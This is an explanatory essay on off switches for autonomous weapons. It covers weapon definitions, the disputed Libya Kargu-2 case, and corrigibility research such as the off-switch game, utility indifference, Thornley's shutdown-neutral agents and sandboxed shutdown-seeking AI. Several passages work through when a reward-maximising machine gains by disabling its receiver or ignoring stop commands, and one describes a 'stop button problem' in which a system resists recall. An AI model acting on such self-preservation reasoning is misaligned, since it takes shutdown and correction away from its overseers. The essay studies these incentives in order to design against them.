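# Off Switches and Autonomous Weapons: Would Designers Want a Military Robot That Accepts Being Shut Down?

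## What autonomous weapons are and why an off switch is a problem at all

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Navies have had simple ones for decades, mostly guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Governments have argued at the United Nations since 2014 over what to do about the more capable kinds. Part of the difficulty is the off switch, which here means any way for people to stop a machine, such as a button, a radio command or a cut in power.

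A delivery robot on a pavement should stop when its depot sends a stop command. It should also stop when a passer-by hits the red button on its back because it is about to roll over a child's foot. A false alarm only makes one parcel late. But suppose an armed drone receives a shutdown signal an hour's flight into enemy territory. The signal may come from the commanders and operators entitled to direct it, who have just learned that the building ahead is a hospital, or from an enemy who has worked out how to imitate them. If the drone obeys every such signal, the enemy can bring it down with a transmitter, but if it obeys none, nobody can call off a mistaken attack.

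Jammers already give the enemy a crude version of that transmitter. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 report by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and nearly all of them depend on a continuous link to a person. Jamming that link makes most of them crash or drift off course. The obvious remedy is to build a machine that can finish the mission alone. But the same link also carries the stop command, so a designer who makes the machine work without it may also remove the means of shutting it down.

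### Two definitions and three weapons

Most discussions start from the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" means attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that these categories depend on what the person does and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine is. A crude sensor wired to a trigger can therefore qualify as autonomous even though a far more sophisticated machine that waits for a person to pick each target does not.

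In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, defined autonomous weapons a little differently, as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Its newer position paper, *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, and the version from the ICRC (2026) use "select and engage" instead, which is close to the American wording. The ICRC adds that a person activates the weapon, which then strikes when its sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the heat of a tank engine or the speed and shape of a missile. The user therefore does not choose, and may not know, the particular target or the exact time and place of the strike. This matters for an off switch because the person holding it may not know there is anything to stop until the strike has begun.

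Three familiar systems show how the definitions sort weapons in practice.

A ship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, is meant to hit missiles that have got past all other defences. The crew has only seconds to respond, so it puts the gun in automatic mode, and the gun then finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself. This makes it autonomous under both definitions. The directive classes it as an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon because a sailor can halt the firing. It exempts such guns from the special high-level review that other autonomous weapons need, provided that they defend against sudden or massed attacks and shoot at equipment, not people. An off switch poses little difficulty here because only the crew is on board to use it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) gave the exemption only to weapons defending manned ships, vehicles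 and installations. Paul Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of that version, notes in *NOTEWORTHY*, his annotated copy of the new text, that the earlier rule put people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand, and that the 2023 version no longer requires this.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Whether it counts as autonomous depends on how people use it. If an operator watching the video picks out one truck and the munition homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American directive and falls outside the ICRC's definition. If the operator instead sends it to attack any vehicle that fits a profile, it is autonomous under both definitions. Under the directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if the operator selects a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of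 enemy tanks. A model of tank is not a group, so a munition looking for any tank of that model is autonomous. Scharre thinks this is the most significant clarification in the revision. The same munition can often be used either way, and the department counts a weapon with any autonomous mode as autonomous when deciding what to review.

A remotely piloted drone, whose pilot chooses the target and fires, is not an autonomous weapon under either wording, even if software does much of the flying. A missile it launches may be semi-autonomous if it steers itself to the target the pilot chose. But designers decide what the drone does when it loses contact with its pilot, and if it went on to find its own targets, it would become an autonomous weapon.

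Both definitions have unclear boundaries. For example, the directive excludes mines, although a mine fits the ICRC's description fairly well, because a person lays it and later pressure on a sensor sets it off. "Landmines are essentially simple autonomous weapons", the researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Live Science in *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. The simplest landmines also can't be switched off remotely.

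### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, lawyers and journalists tend to use different terms. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop watches and can veto an attack. With humans out of the loop, nobody can approve or veto an attack once the weapon is active. The Congressional Research Service pairs these terms with the American categories: in the loop with semi-autonomous, on the loop with supervised, and out of the loop with "full autonomy". The match is imperfect because the briefing contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, while the directive's glossary classifies supervised weapons as autonomous, since they need no further input to fire.

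The on-the-loop category depends on a working off switch. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators intervene and terminate attacks "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Without a working stop command, the human is out of the loop, however the weapon is classified. When a person must approve each attack, a link failure prevents new attacks, so jamming protects the target. But if the person can only veto attacks, a jammed link removes the veto and the attack goes ahead, possibly destroying the target.

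Keeping a person in the loop takes a lot of labor. Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind one small drone hitting one target in Ukraine, including a commander who decides to attack. American policy does not require a human in the loop, though Michael Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and world leaders keep saying it does. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a commander can satisfy this by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

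The directive places two reasonable but competing demands on the off switch, and a designer has to meet both with the same receiver. Trained operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. The directive also requires protection against tampering, in proportion to the harm that could follow if "unauthorized parties" interfered.

### The quarrel over the American definition

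There is no agreed international definition, and the American one is under review. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the Defense Secretary's newer title) 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. A few months earlier, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The 90 days ended in early September, but the 2023 wording still appears to be the public version.

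Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and he wants to keep the existing categories but update them. Bondar and Mande would go further. They argue that the decision to strike is moving into the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, though people still picture the weapon as the thing that flies. Their definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without a further human step, whether it is built into a munition or is a program that directs munitions.

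They have a point about the gap, because the 2023 text expressly excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and an office could plausibly put a targeting program in that category. The weakness in their remedy is that they interpret their own definition to cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That is far broader than selecting and engaging targets, and could include a camera drone or a program that ranks intelligence reports. The narrower version seems more usable. If it were adopted, it would also move the off switch from the drone to the program that sent it, because halting one drone does little if the program can assign the same target to the next.

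### What happened in Libya

Claims that an autonomous weapon has already attacked people usually rest on a single paragraph about Libya. In March 2020 the UN-recognised government in Tripoli began an offensive against General Khalifa Haftar's forces. A year later a UN panel of experts wrote that Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. The panel added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without any data link between operator and munition. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage.

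The Kargu-2 is a Turkish loitering munition. Its maker, STM, says it uses machine-learning object classification to select and engage targets, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. When journalists noticed the paragraph in the spring of 2021, some headlines claimed much more than it did. The articles themselves were often more careful. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) called the event a probable first only "if confirmed".

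It is fair to conclude that a weapon with an advertised autonomous mode took part in the war in Libya, but it is only possible, not proven, that it chose and killed a person by itself. Investigators found the remains of a Kargu-2 there, according to Live Science. But the panel's sentence joins ordinary combat drones and autonomous weapons with an "or", and does not attribute any particular strike to either. "Remotely engaged" suggests, if anything, that a person was at the controls. The remark about the data link describes what the munition could do, not how it was used that month. Wreckage would not show how it was used either, since a munition with two modes leaves the same debris in both. It is also not certain that anyone died. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) noted that the report did not mention casualties, and another news story,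 kept in the AI Incident Database, says the same about deaths, although Axios took the experts to imply that the attack had probably killed soldiers.

Newer evidence from Ukraine is also unclear. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia's V2U comes closest, but later write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". They may be using different standards in the two passages. They use "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a machine plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies its target and chooses how to strike. The directive requires only that the weapon select and engage targets, so a drone could count as autonomous under the directive without meeting Bondar and Mande's definition.

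### Intelligence robots, and machines that pursue a score

An enemy would also like to switch off intelligence robots, which collect information covertly and are usually unarmed. Examples include surveillance drones and underwater vehicles left to listen outside naval harbours. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, so its rules on deactivation and tampering do not cover them. An intelligence robot that misses a stop command is unlikely to kill anyone, though it may cause a diplomatic crisis. If it obeys a forged command, the enemy may capture the robot and its recordings, and learn roughly what its owners wanted to know.

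So far the worry has been whether a machine can tell a true stop command from a false one. Research on AI safety raises another worry, which would remain even if every command were genuine. It concerns machines that are trained or programmed to maximise a numerical score, called a reward function. For example, a designer might give a reconnaissance drone one point for every hour of usable video of a harbour. The drone's software compares the actions open to it and picks the one expected to earn the most points in total.

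Such a machine can have a reason to avoid shutdown even though nobody put survival into the score. Suppose the drone has seven points still to collect, there is a one-in-ten chance that its operators will switch it off first, and disabling its own receiver would take up filming time worth half a point. Leaving the receiver alone loses it 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 points on average, while disabling it loses 0.5, so the drone scores higher on average by disabling it. In general, if *p* is the chance of shutdown, *V* the score still to be won and *c* the points lost by blocking the switch, blocking it gives the higher expected score whenever *pV* is greater than *c*, whatever the points are awarded for. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system pursuing almost any goal will tend to protect itself unless its designers take specific steps against this, because a machine that has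 stopped achieves nothing further. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), placed self-preservation among a handful of aims that help achieve nearly every other aim.

The argument applies only if the machine somehow represents its own switch and has some action available that affects it. A program that only sorts camera images into trucks and not-trucks meets neither condition, and nothing on record suggests that the Kargu-2 meets either. The calculation also assumes that shutdown is worth nothing to the machine. The off-switch game, a small mathematical model of a machine and the person who can stop it, was built to question that assumption. In the formula, *p* is the chance that somebody presses the switch, and the score is the same whether that person is the enemy or the drone's own commander.

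## When a machine has reason to let itself be switched off

Suppose the designer stops scoring the reconnaissance drone by hours of video and uses a score that depends on what its commander wants, while leaving the drone partly uncertain about what that is. If the commander reaches for the switch, she has probably noticed something she dislikes, so the drone may score higher by letting her stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a game, and much of the later work extends or criticizes it.

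### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering some action, whose value to the human is a number *U*, positive if the action is good for her and negative if it is bad. She knows *U* but can't write down her preferences fully enough to program them in, so the robot has only a probability distribution over *U*. Its score is whatever the human ends up with. The robot moves first and has three options:

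- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. This yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either presses the switch, which yields 0, or lets the robot go ahead, which yields *U*.

Assume for now that the human is rational, in the narrow sense that she presses the switch exactly when *U* is negative. Waiting then yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. If the robot doesn't wait, it has to choose between acting and switching itself off on its present information, and the better option has expected value max(E[*U*], 0).

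The first quantity is never smaller than the second. In every possible case max(*U*, 0) is at least *U* and at least 0, so its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0. The first quantity is strictly larger whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*. This is the paper's main theorem.

Suppose the drone could make a low pass over the harbour to get sharper pictures. The pass is worth +10 to the commander if she cares most about detail and −10 if she cares most about staying unnoticed. The drone assigns these cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Making the pass without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the drone waits, she approves the pass when she wants it and stops it when she doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The 4-point gain comes from the losses she prevents, and the drone would give up that gain by disabling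 its receiver.

Confidence alone doesn't make acting better than waiting. If the drone were 99 percent sure that she wanted the pass, acting would be worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9.

The result depends on the human's decision to press the switch being connected to *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human with a bolt of lightning, which can also switch a robot off, but does so whether or not the robot is about to do something bad. A robot never does better by waiting for lightning than by taking the better of two options, acting or switching itself off. In the earlier *pV* calculation, the commander was like lightning, because whether she pressed the switch was unrelated to the value of carrying on.

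A reward function is shutdown-tolerant if the machine gains nothing by preventing its own shutdown. The theorem shows that a robot has such a reward function if it serves the human, is unsure what she wants, and expects her to choose correctly.

### Certainty and human error

The advantage of waiting disappears if the robot is certain of its goal. A drone that assigns probability 1 to +10 scores 10 by acting and 10 by waiting for a commander who never errs, so it gains nothing by waiting. If there is any chance that she will press the switch by mistake, waiting is worse. A machine that takes a fixed reward function as the final word on what is good is always in this position. (An off switch would still be useful to its owner, who may know some fact about the world that the machine lacks.)

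People do make mistakes, of course. Suppose the commander makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the pass is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

With a 10 percent error rate, waiting is worth 5 points, well above the 2 from acting. At 40 percent the two are equal, and above that the drone does better on average by acting without asking. More generally, let *G* be the gains the robot expects from acting (probability times size) and *L* the losses. When acting looks better than doing nothing, waiting is better still only if the error rate *e* is below *L*/(*G* + *L*), which is 4/10 in this example. A robot that sees little risk in its own plan has a small *L*, so it has reason to wait only if its supervisor makes very few errors.

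Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always wait. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool: the car knows fairly well what it is supposed to do, the toddler is a poor judge of driving, and nobody sensible would give her an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a formula for the advantage of waiting, Δ:

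Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to let the action proceed as *U* rises, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her interventions depend on *U*, and it increases with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random.

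A designer could therefore strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it extremely uncertain. In the paper's simulations, however, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that bell-shaped beliefs and the original paper's formula for human mistakes are often unnatural. They replace both with a more general treatment that needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each case. One probability is wrong in the printed statement of their main theorem but correct in the proof. The expression 6 − 10*e* is a special case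 in which the error rate is the same for good and bad actions.

Separating the two error rates is useful because they have different effects. A commander can be far too cautious and still be worth waiting for. If she wrongly stops half of the good passes but never lets a bad one through, waiting is worth 3, while acting without her is worth 2. If she approves everything, waiting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so the drone gains nothing by waiting for her.

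*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) raises two objections to the claim that uncertain machines will defer to people. One is that a machine may not value learning. The theorem resembles an older result by the statistician I. J. Good, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off in expectation. Good's result assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives special weight to worst cases can reasonably refuse information because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so real machines will at best approximate it. These points show that exceptions exist, but not that they are common. Neth replies that one failure could be irreversible, and that people who advertise "provably beneficial" machines should supply the missing argument.

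I think his other objection is more damaging, because it applies even to a perfectly rational machine. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants and the robot always hears it correctly. But if the answer the robot receives has a chance ε of being wrong, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the robot will book without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2 percent. Errors could come from noise on the line, or from Alice lying or deceiving herself.

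Neth adds that deferring to Alice is different from learning from her. A robot that can hear her answer and then do as it likes never loses by listening. But at an error rate of 2 percent, it would book the hotel whatever she said, so it has no reason to obey her.

Neth grants that overruling a noisy signal is rational from the point of view of a robot with good grounds for its confidence, but that confidence comes from the probabilities the robot started with. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would no longer need to write down human preferences correctly. If they have to get the starting probabilities right instead, they may not be much better off.

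### Errors in the machine

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers what happens when programmers make a mistake in a robot built on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. In one example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds, depending on what the human wants. There is a 10 percent chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error, which turns the −50 into +54. A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it calculates that the risky action is better in both cases. The result is a loss of 50 in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5 points. Since even the best possible outcome brings only 2 points, the robot is not worth running, whatever instructions the human gives.

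An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. A faulty robot can be uncertain about the human's preferences, as the theory recommends, and still use the wrong formula to interpret everything it learns about them.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to, whatever its reward function recommends. The human can now order the safe action first and order a shutdown if the robot does something else. This strategy earns 1 point from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot has a route that avoids the point where the switch works, it takes that route, and the expected value is negative again.

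Carey concludes that an off switch is for when other safeguards have failed, so it should depend on as little as possible, perhaps one small module that engineers can verify separately. This seems right to me, because the off-switch game explains why a well-designed machine would accept shutdown, but the machines people most need to stop are likely to be those whose design went wrong.

### Compensation, ignorance and interruption

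Some researchers have tried to make machines accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty about human preferences. Nate Soares and colleagues named the general aim "corrigibility" in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. In Carey's summary of their conditions, a corrigible machine has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, no incentive to prevent the press, no incentive to press the button itself, and an incentive to create other machines only if those also obey shutdown commands.

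One approach, utility indifference, gives the machine as much reward as it would lose by being shut down. Suppose the drone has 7 points still to collect when its commander switches it off, and the reward function credits it with 7 points at that moment. The drone then loses nothing by being shut down, so disabling the receiver would gain it nothing and would use up filming time worth half a point. It therefore leaves the receiver alone.

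But this only works while tampering leaves the machine worse off. If disabling the receiver saved enough battery for a few more minutes of filming, the drone would disable it to gain a tenth of a point. Carey considers this just as realistic as the case where tampering is harmful to the machine, since the parts and computing power behind a shutdown button might be useful for something else. Compensation exact enough to keep the machine always indifferent leaves its choice undefined. Breaking every tie in the human's favour would make it defer whenever it could shut down, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine. A compensated machine also behaves as though shutdown will never happen, so it has no reason to keep its receiver working.

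A designer could instead offer a large fixed bonus for shutting down. Carey points out that even a properly working machine would then shut down to collect the bonus, and do nothing useful. If the bonus is too small, the machine would still have reason to resist shutdown. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a toy model in which a supervisor's requests interrupt a learner's own reward, and the learner can disable the supervisor. It does so when the reward for serving her falls below about 0.82 times what it earns for itself, so the reward for cooperating would have to grow along with everything else the learner could earn.

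Another idea is to keep the machine from learning that shutdown is possible. Wängberg and colleagues list this as "ignorance". It requires the machine to hold a false belief, which it may later correct and which may distort its other beliefs in the meantime.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) addresses a problem that arises during training. Suppose trainers stop a practice drone every time it strays towards a village. They only want to keep it out of trouble for the moment, but it records low scores near the village and may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong show that some learning methods can prevent this. Off-policy methods estimate the value of the best available behaviour even while the machine is doing something else. If interruptions aren't too frequent, these methods learn the same behaviour they would have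 learned without them.

Orseau and Armstrong's result protects the learning process from interruptions, but it doesn't give the finished machine a reason to accept one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the two results as complementary for this reason. They use their game to study when the best behaviour includes letting a human stop the robot, while Orseau and Armstrong study when a robot can still learn the best behaviour despite being stopped.

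### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Elliott Thornley proposes removing the machine's preferences about when it is shut down. His *The shutdown problem* (2024) describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It also proves three theorems suggesting that this is hard. Roughly, an agent that can rank every pair of outcomes will be neutral between a short life and a long one only if it values them exactly equally. If the long life then becomes slightly better, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown, and if the short one does, it has a reason to seek shutdown.

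Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, therefore gives up the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of options. He would train agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. "Preference" here describes only behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. During training, the agent gets less reward if it keeps choosing the same length of life, and it can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing the length at random.

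In practice, any option leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley argues that the agent will compare the options separately for each length of time before shutdown, and won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. So it wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown.

Thornley illustrates this with a machine that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip and has a 90 percent chance of stopping there. Otherwise it goes on to make 3 in total. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90 percent chance of surviving to make the other 2. An ordinary maximiser expects 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. Thornley's agent instead compares the two choices separately for each time shutdown could come. If shutdown comes early, allowing it gives 1 paperclip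 and resisting gives 0. If it comes late, allowing it gives 3 and resisting gives 2. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it, even though its goal is worthless to everyone else.

This is an advantage over the off-switch game, which needs the machine to serve the human. Thornley also acknowledges weaknesses. An agent might resist shutdown by accident, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. It might also be reckless, because the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it. In one example, an agent steals 2 dollars for its user when it could have earned 1 honestly, although the theft makes early shutdown almost certain and so probably costs the user a further 100 dollars. An agent might even arrange in advance for another robot to block the shutdown if it receives a particular piece of good news. Thornley thinks such arrangements would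 usually have some downside for the agent, and that those with the smallest downside would be easy to notice. He and his co-authors have tested the training method with good results, but only on simple agents.

Thornley can define shutdown as receiving a specific signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count and his agent still takes care to avoid it. A drone built on this plan could dodge a missile yet use no resources to avoid a stop command, which is roughly what its own side would want.

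### Machines that aim to be shut down

The remaining design makes shutdown the machine's main goal. In 2016, Jarryd Martin and colleagues analysed machines that prefer to stop existing, and Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson discussed the idea in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025). Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops it as a precaution against a system that turns out more capable than its developers expected. The system does useful work as a secondary goal if it is too weak to shut itself down, but switches itself off if it is strong enough to be dangerous.

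Conitzer would put the system inside two nested sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments. The developers make the outer one as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any ability worth worrying about is enough to escape it. They place a shutdown button between the two. If they were worried about unrestricted internet access, for example, they could set up a public website that triggers the shutdown when the system visits it.

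The goal of being switched off is easy to specify badly. A system with only that goal might pursue it drastically. An armed drone, for instance, could fly at the nearest air-defence battery to get itself shot down. The system might also build other machines first to make sure that it is shut down. Conitzer suggests giving it the goal of shutting down by pressing the button, quickly and with little effect on anything else, but he admits that this too is hard to specify.

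Conitzer's informal proof that the plan works depends on several conditions. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is already enough to escape the inner sandbox. The developers must test a system at that lower level before they build a stronger one, so ability can't jump too far at once. The system must press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. This last condition looks the least likely to hold. A developer whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and Conitzer expects that repeated attempts would eventually go wrong. Even if the system takes years to escape the inner sandbox and shut itself down, people may have come to depend on it by then.

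### Who is at the switch

None of these designs establishes who is switching the robot off. In the off-switch game, pressing the switch gives the robot information about *U* only because the person pressing it is also the person whose interests the robot serves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention adding a second human but leave it for future work. Under indifference, the robot receives the same compensation whoever ends the mission. Carey's hard-coded stop works for anyone who can issue the instruction, and Thornley's agent is neutral about a signal whether it comes from its commander or from someone imitating her.

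For a household robot, this simplification is usually harmless. But a weapon has an enemy who would like to stop it when it is doing well for its own side. Wängberg and colleagues model a human who makes mistakes as a rational player who sometimes wants the exact opposite of what is good for her, which nearly describes an enemy. If such a player always held the drone's switch, *e* would be 1 and waiting would be worth 6 − 10 = −4. The drone would do better to switch itself off, and better still to ignore the switch and make the pass.

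## The argument that weapons are an exception

If an enemy always controlled a drone's switch, the drone would do better to ignore it. This suggests that the research on off switches may not apply to weapons at all. Nobody seems to have published that argument in full, but it is easy to reconstruct:

1. An enemy gains by stopping the weapon.
2. A machine that accepts shutdown will stop for whoever reaches the switch.
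3. The weapon is worth most where the enemy is trying hardest to stop it.
4. Its designer will therefore not want to give it a shutdown-tolerant reward function.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, discusses a similar argument in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He answers the objection that if a weapon restricts itself under jamming, the enemy "will jam continuously and create sanctuary". But the article is about what a weapon may do after losing its link, not how to reward it.

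An enemy usually gains by stopping a weapon, and the weapon is usually worth most where the enemy tries hardest to stop it. A drone that can destroy an air-defence radar is most useful where a radar crew is trying to shoot it down. The argument's weak point is its claim that a machine that accepts shutdown will stop for anyone. "Shutdown" also covers several events that a designer would want to treat differently.

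### Four events that "shutdown" can mean

The weapon's own side may send a stop command, perhaps because a ceasefire has begun. The switch exists for such cases, and the enemy's wish to stop the weapon is no reason to make it resist its own commanders. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns of a "stop button problem", in which a system resists a command because it classifies the command as interference with its mission, for example when commanders try to recall a unit after a situation has de-escalated.

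An enemy may also forge a stop command. The argument for an exception is right in this case, because the designer wants the weapon to ignore the command.

The enemy may instead shoot the weapon down, catch it in a net or cut its power. The designer normally wants the weapon to escape, which is consistent with the theory of the off switch. An incoming missile, like the lightning in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' comparison, is not evidence about whether the mission is worth completing.

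Finally, a jammer, a hill or a fault may cut the link, so that no command arrives. Lin and Ford's *I, Spy Robot*, a chapter on the ethics of robots in intelligence work, mentions a 2010 incident in which a software anomaly left operators without control of an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed American helicopter, for about half an hour. It strayed into restricted airspace over Washington, DC. A weapon that has lost its link has no command to resist, so its own side needs to set a rule beforehand for what it may do alone.

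The sanctuary objection applies to this rule because jamming would protect any target from a weapon that stopped whenever it lost its link. Oktenli replies that a weapon can lose permission to attack but keep permission to navigate, track a target, relay data or go home. It might still attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed. He would also have a weapon lose permissions immediately when its information deteriorates, but regain them slowly, after a sustained run of good readings or fresh input from an operator. Otherwise an enemy could influence when the weapon may fire by using short bursts of jamming, which can be cheaper and harder to locate than a continuous signal.

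Oktenli's rule seems sensible, but part of the objection still holds. An enemy who jams the area around a headquarters mainly wants to prevent an attack there, and under this rule jamming will often succeed. The weapon's own side has to decide before launch whether it can accept losing the attack. A weapon that follows this decision isn't resisting its commanders, even if they decided it should carry on despite jamming.

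The argument therefore supports resistance to forged commands and physical attack, including most attempts at capture, but not to the weapon's own side. However, a simple reward for completing the mission, like the reconnaissance drone's score for hours of video, encourages both kinds of resistance.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, draws on Thornley's theorems to argue that useful qualities in an agent, such as patience, can strengthen its incentive to interfere with its shutdown button. A loitering munition needs a good deal of patience because it may circle for hours before a target appears. A radio that discards messages without the right code is a safer defence against forged commands, because it gives the weapon no reason to keep itself running.

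### A worked example with an enemy

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what the designer's choice depends on. A commander sends a drone to attack what looks like an ammunition store. With probability *p* = 0.05 the mission is a mistake, and completing it does harm *L* = 100. Otherwise completing it is worth *V* = 10. If the mission is a mistake, the drone's own side stops it in time with probability *r* = 0.9. The enemy forges a stop command with probability *q*, whether or not the mission is a mistake. The drone can't tell genuine commands from forged ones, so the designer must make it obey all stop commands or none.

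If the drone ignores stop commands, the mission is worth

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5

on average. If it obeys them, a sound mission succeeds only if the enemy forges nothing. A mistaken mission does harm only if the drone's own side fails to stop it and the enemy forges nothing. Obeying is therefore worth

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*V* − *p*(1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*L* = 9(1 − *q*).

Comparing the two, obeying is better when

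*pL*[1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)] > (1 − *p*)*qV*.

The left side is the harm that stop commands prevent, including harm from the occasional mistaken attack that a forged command happens to end. The right side is the value of the sound missions lost to forged commands. With these numbers, obeying is better as long as *q* is below 0.5, so the designer would do better by removing the receiver only if the enemy could stop more than half the drones.

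It can be right to obey a command that is probably forged. If *q* is 0.2, about 80 percent of the drones that receive a stop command are on sound missions. But the command raises the probability that the mission is a mistake from 5 percent to about 19 percent. Since a mistake does ten times as much harm as a success does good, carrying on would be worth about −11.

Other assumptions give different limits:

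| Change to the example | Obeying is better while *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| The enemy forges commands only on sound missions | 0.47 |
| The drone's own side also wrongly stops one sound mission in ten | 0.44 |
| Jamming blocks half of the genuine stop commands (*r* = 0.45) | 0.33 |
| The designer counts the harm as only 10 | 0.048 |
| Jamming blocks every genuine stop command (*r* = 0) | 0 (ignoring is always better) |
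| One mission in ten is a mistake (*p* = 0.10) | No limit (obeying is always better) |

Apart from jamming, the largest drop comes from how the designer weighs the harm of a mistaken attack. Such an attack mostly hurts people who have no say in the design, and a designer who counts their deaths as no worse than a failed mission will want the robot to ignore stop commands even if forgeries are rare. If jamming blocks every genuine command, any command that arrives comes from the enemy, so ignoring it is better at every *q* above 0.

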